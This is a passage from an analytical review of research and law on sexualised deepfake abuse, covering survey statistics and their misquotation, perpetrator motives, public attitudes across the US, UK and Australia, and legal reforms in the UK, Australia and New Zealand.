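### The Australian teenagers

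Cubitt and colleagues found the same reversal among teenagers in a survey from March and April 2026. Girls were more likely than boys to say that someone had shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18 (7.5% against 5.0%). But among those who reported this, 37.5% of boys said AI was involved, compared with 19.7% of girls. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated victimisation "disproportionately targeted boys".

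Those percentages are shares of victims. Multiplying the rates gives about 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls, so the difference mostly disappears. The comparison also rests on fewer than 20 boys and about a dozen girls. In this sample, AI played a part in a larger share of the boys' cases, but the survey can't establish that a boy is more likely than a girl to have a fake sexual image of himself passed around.

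The gap between boys and girls was wider for sexual requests from adults online, where 19.8% of boys and 3.2% of girls who had received one said AI was involved. But the survey's definition of AI included altered voices and chatbots as well as images, so many of these cases may not have involved a fake picture of the victim. Cubitt and colleagues also counted "don't know" as "no", which they acknowledge probably makes their estimates of AI involvement too low. If girls answered "don't know" more often than boys, this would also widen the gap.

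## How the study has been used and followed up

For several years, researchers who wanted a figure for this kind of abuse had little besides the 2022 article to cite. In 2024, Sippy and colleagues called it one of the few primary surveys of the public's exposure to deepfakes. They also surveyed 1,403 UK adults, but asked mainly whether people had come across deepfakes and what they feared from them. The "8% Create" in their subtitle means that 8% of those surveyed had ever made a deepfake of any kind, including harmless face-swaps. This figure is easy to confuse with the roughly 8% of the earlier study's respondents who admitted to altered-image abuse in 2019.

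Umbach and colleagues cite the article for its findings about who is most at risk, and they keep its wording, "digitally altered".

Explicit criticism is harder to find. Sippy and colleagues warn that the evidence may be out of date, which is a concern about the age of the data rather than the survey's method. Umbach and colleagues criticise research on image-based abuse more generally. They write that most studies rely on convenience samples and that questions about "posting", "sharing" and "sending" may not measure the same thing. They also describe their overall rate of 22.6% as an increase on earlier ones, which is odd because the 2019 survey found 37.7%.

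### How the 14.1% changed its meaning

The study's 14.1% figure is the share of respondents aged 16 to 64 who reported abuse involving an image altered with any digital tool. People who quote it often change part of that description. Sippy and colleagues first apply the figure to "deepfake and digitally altered images", then call the same results "deepfake image abuse".

Some of the confusion comes from the authors themselves. In their 2025 article, Flynn, Powell, Eaton and Scott define sexualised deepfake abuse as involving images altered "using AI technologies", and cite the 2022 article for this. They later quote the 2022 article's figure of "over 14%", correctly describing the images as digitally altered. A reader who combines the two would conclude that one in seven people had been a victim of AI deepfakes by 2019, which the survey cannot show. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse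 across three nations* (2026), by Eaton, Scott and colleagues, also cites the 2022 article when defining the abuse as a kind of AI-generated media.

The reported age range has changed too. In March 2024, Flynn, Powell, Eaton and Scott wrote in a commentary for the news service 360info that the respondents were aged 16 to 84, probably a typing error for 64. The figure reappeared the next month in Monash Lens' *Legal loopholes don’t help victims of sexualised deepfakes abuse* (2024), and Tatler Asia repeated it. The mistake matters a little, because a survey that included people in their seventies would probably have found a lower rate.

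More importantly, the 360info commentary changes which groups are described as among the most victimised. It lists people with disabilities, Indigenous Australians, LGBTQI+ respondents and people aged 16 to 29. In the abstract of the 2022 article, Flynn and colleagues also include men, and say that racial minorities were over-represented only among perpetrators. Indigenous Australians may still have had a high rate as a separate group, but "LGBTQI+" is too broad because the results leave out transgender and non-binary respondents. The commentary's omission of men is more misleading, especially as readers are told in its next paragraph that women appear in around 90% of sexual deepfake videos online.

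### Why people make the images

The yes-or-no items in the 2019 survey showed how many respondents were perpetrators, but not why they did it. For their 2025 article, Flynn, Powell, Eaton and Scott used the June 2024 interviews with ten Australian perpetrators and 15 victims. Eight of the perpetrators were men and 11 of the victims were women. A recruitment company invited participants from its database. The audio-only Zoom interviews lasted 48 minutes on average.

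The researchers counted threats to create an image as a fourth form of abuse, alongside creating, sharing and threatening to share. Nine victims had images created of them, eight had images shared, eight were threatened with creation and seven with sharing, an average of about two forms each. All ten perpetrators had created and shared images, and one had also made threats. The study's definition was broader than the one at the start of the article because it included the use of "AI, digital tools or software". One man described doctoring real sexual images to make them look worse.

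Making the images took little effort. One man said he had searched Google, found a website and put a picture in. Another used a nudify app. They mostly shared the images through messaging services such as WhatsApp, though one man also had his images printed on T-shirts.

The researchers identified four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm, and approval from friends. Four victims had met someone online who then demanded money and threatened to share fake sexual images of them if they refused. A man the researchers call Lincoln would not undress during a video call, so the blackmailer took a shirtless photograph from his Facebook page and turned it into a nude. When Lincoln refused to pay, at least one of his friends received the fake image. None of the ten perpetrators described doing this for money, but professional blackmailers are unlikely to volunteer for an interview through a research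 database.

Perpetrators who wanted to cause harm were taking revenge on a partner or former partner, or on someone who had rejected them. Eugene, for instance, impersonated his ex-partner on three dating apps and gave anyone who interacted with the profiles access to fake nudes of him. Another man sent fakes of a former girlfriend to WhatsApp groups at their workplace, and to one that included her adult daughter.

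Only perpetrators, particularly those over 35, mentioned curiosity. They were more curious about the technology than about sex, and one described a "little God like buzz" at being able to make such a thing. But they all later shared what they made, so curiosity was rarely the whole explanation.

Louis said that sharing real nudes of women was a way to show off a sexual conquest, whereas with fakes his friends admired his skill and asked how he had done it. Luca made fake pictures and videos of male friends having sex with other men, as a joke for their stag parties, and Idris made images of a friend whom others had teased for "acting a bit gay". The victims were men, but the jokes depend on ideas about how men should behave, which is close to what Boyle means by gendered violence.

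The researchers relate this to male peer support theory, which the criminologist Walter DeKeseredy developed to explain how men's friends can encourage and excuse the abuse of women. In Monash University's press release *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Flynn describes the behaviour as normal "among some young men". That may be true, but the perpetrators in the study were 37 on average, and the oldest was 53.

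### Playing down the harm

Most of the perpetrators recognised that sexual deepfakes could be harmful, but not that their own had been. The researchers compare the perpetrators' excuses with the "techniques of neutralization" that Gresham Sykes and David Matza described in 1957, which are ways of justifying conduct that a person knows others condemn, such as denying it hurt anyone or saying the victim deserved it. One perpetrator called his images "art". Another, Deon, belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and circulated pictures from a woman's account on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. A few members objected, but most thought she was "fair game" because she had posted the originals herself.

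Some victims also played down what had happened, pointing out that nobody had physically hurt them. Three victims had tried to report the abuse to police, but officers took no action. They advised one victim to get a new phone number and told another to delete the photograph. None of the perpetrators had faced legal consequences.

Flynn, Powell, Eaton and Scott conclude that accessible tools, social acceptance and a lack of punishment have drawn in people who might not otherwise have committed this abuse. Their sample gives that idea only mixed support, because seven of the ten perpetrators had also abused people using genuine images. Accessible tools may explain why those seven made deepfakes, but not why they were willing to abuse someone.

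The researchers also found more abuse by strangers and friends, and less by partners and ex-partners, than the 2022 article did. They warn that this may reflect how they recruited participants. The sample included only 15 victims, so the four blackmail cases alone could account for much of the difference.

### How other people judge it

In November 2024, Eaton and colleagues tested whether members of the public play down the harm as perpetrators and police do, in an experiment on 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia. Each participant saw one of six nude images of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. None of the images showed a real person, but participants were asked to imagine that someone had downloaded a clothed picture from social media, put it through an "undressing" app and posted the result. They rated the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm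 to the victim on scales from 1 to 5, separately for creating and sharing the image.

Contrary to what Eaton and colleagues had expected, participants did not blame women more than men. They thought women suffered slightly more harm, both from creation (4.17 against 4.04 for men) and from sharing (4.22 against 4.07). The researchers attribute this difference to a stereotype, since the circumstances were identical. But women report more harm than men in surveys, so participants could have been making a reasonable guess.

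The participants' own sex made more difference. Men rated the harm from creation at 3.98 and women at 4.23, whether the victim was male or female. Americans blamed victims more than British or Australian participants did (2.58 for creation, against 2.26 and 2.32) and thought the harm less serious. All these effects were small.

The victim's race had no overall effect. Only American participants thought that creating a deepfake harmed a Black woman less (3.78) than an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). Eaton and colleagues suggest that British and Australian participants may have guessed that the study was about race and adjusted their answers, but the bias may instead have been weaker in those countries. The American result needs to be replicated, because it comes from about 115 people per image and did not appear for sharing a deepfake.

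Henry and colleagues studied attitudes toward this abuse with short fictional scenarios that varied who was in the image and what the perpetrator did with it. Their respondents, in the same three countries, strongly condemned AI-generated abuse, though few knew much about the technology. They considered it worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity, and worse to distribute an image than to make one for private use. Lawmakers have tended to make the same distinction between sharing and making fakes, and to penalize sharing first.

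### The argument about law, policing and prevention

The 2022 article discussed law, policing and prevention, and Flynn, Powell and Scott made specific proposals in these areas in the 2024 commentary they wrote with Eaton for 360info. They wanted clearer laws on creating and possessing sexual deepfakes of adults, because most existing laws dealt only with sharing and threats. They expected that a ban on creation would also make nudify apps harder to advertise. They also called for education, training for investigators, and more responsibility for the companies that build or host the tools.

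The interviews led Flynn, Powell, Eaton and Scott to put more emphasis on the tools. In their 2025 article, they propose limits on the availability and advertising of nudify apps, warnings in search results, and screening by pornography sites. They think prevention campaigns should address curiosity and the wish to impress friends, instead of telling potential victims to be careful. They again suggest that governments consider making possession an offence, and write that they know of no such law for images of adults, although South Korea had passed one in 2024.

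Supporters of a creation offence argue that making the image already violates the person in it, and that a file on someone's phone can leak or be used as a threat at any time. Opponents compare a private fake to a sexual fantasy and doubt that police could enforce a ban. A ban is hard to enforce when the victim never finds out, but it would still be useful where someone finds the image before it spreads, or where police can prove who made it but not who posted it.

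Henry and colleagues are more cautious about relying on punishment. They recommend education about sex and technology, better rules for the use of personal data, and restorative justice, in which an offender helps repair the harm.

### The law in the three countries

The law has moved towards what Flynn and colleagues wanted, but this does not show that their article influenced it, because victims, campaigners and other academics were asking for many of the same changes.

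**United Kingdom.** In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but not to create one. The government proposed a creation offence in 2024, and campaigners objected that prosecutors would have to prove the maker's intent. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for that year's election, although Sippy and colleagues wrote that the government had "recently criminalised" creation.

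The next government announced a new plan in January 2025, according to Hörnle's *Deepfakes and the law*. Parliament then passed the creation offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the offence took effect in February 2026. It depends on lack of consent, not on the maker's motive, and a related offence covers asking someone else to make the image. In Scotland, which has its own law, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent is a crime whether the image is real or altered, according to the Scottish Women's Rights Centre's *Fake Images, Real Crime*.

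By March 2024, every Australian state and territory except Tasmania had laws against sharing sexual deepfakes of adults or threatening to do so, according to the 360info commentary. Only Victoria had a specific offence of creating them, and its legislation gives the example of putting someone's face onto a naked photograph from an online magazine. New South Wales passed a creation offence in 2025. The eSafety Commissioner can also order individuals and websites to remove the images.

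A federal law followed in 2024, making it a crime throughout the country to share sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. The offence is more serious if the person who shares the image also made it. Making a fake without sharing it is not an offence under this law.

The Queenslander's *‘I will heal’* (2026) describes the first prosecution under this law. An Adelaide law student altered a teenager's graduation photograph, and the material appeared on several X accounts. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to two counts of creating or altering sexual material without consent and two of using an online service to harass or offend. In September, the victim told the court that she had first seen her graduation photograph on a pornographic website. The prosecutor asked for a sentence that included time in custody, and the judge set sentencing for 22 October.

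**New Zealand.** The law here is less clear. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 prohibits posting an "intimate visual recording" without consent, but Parliament wrote that definition for genuine recordings. A broader offence in the same Act can cover fakes and threatening messages, but prosecutors must prove that the sender intended harm and that the victim suffered serious emotional distress. Neither offence covers someone who makes a fake and keeps it private. In 2025, the MP Laura McClure proposed a bill to extend the definition of an intimate recording to created, synthesised or altered images.
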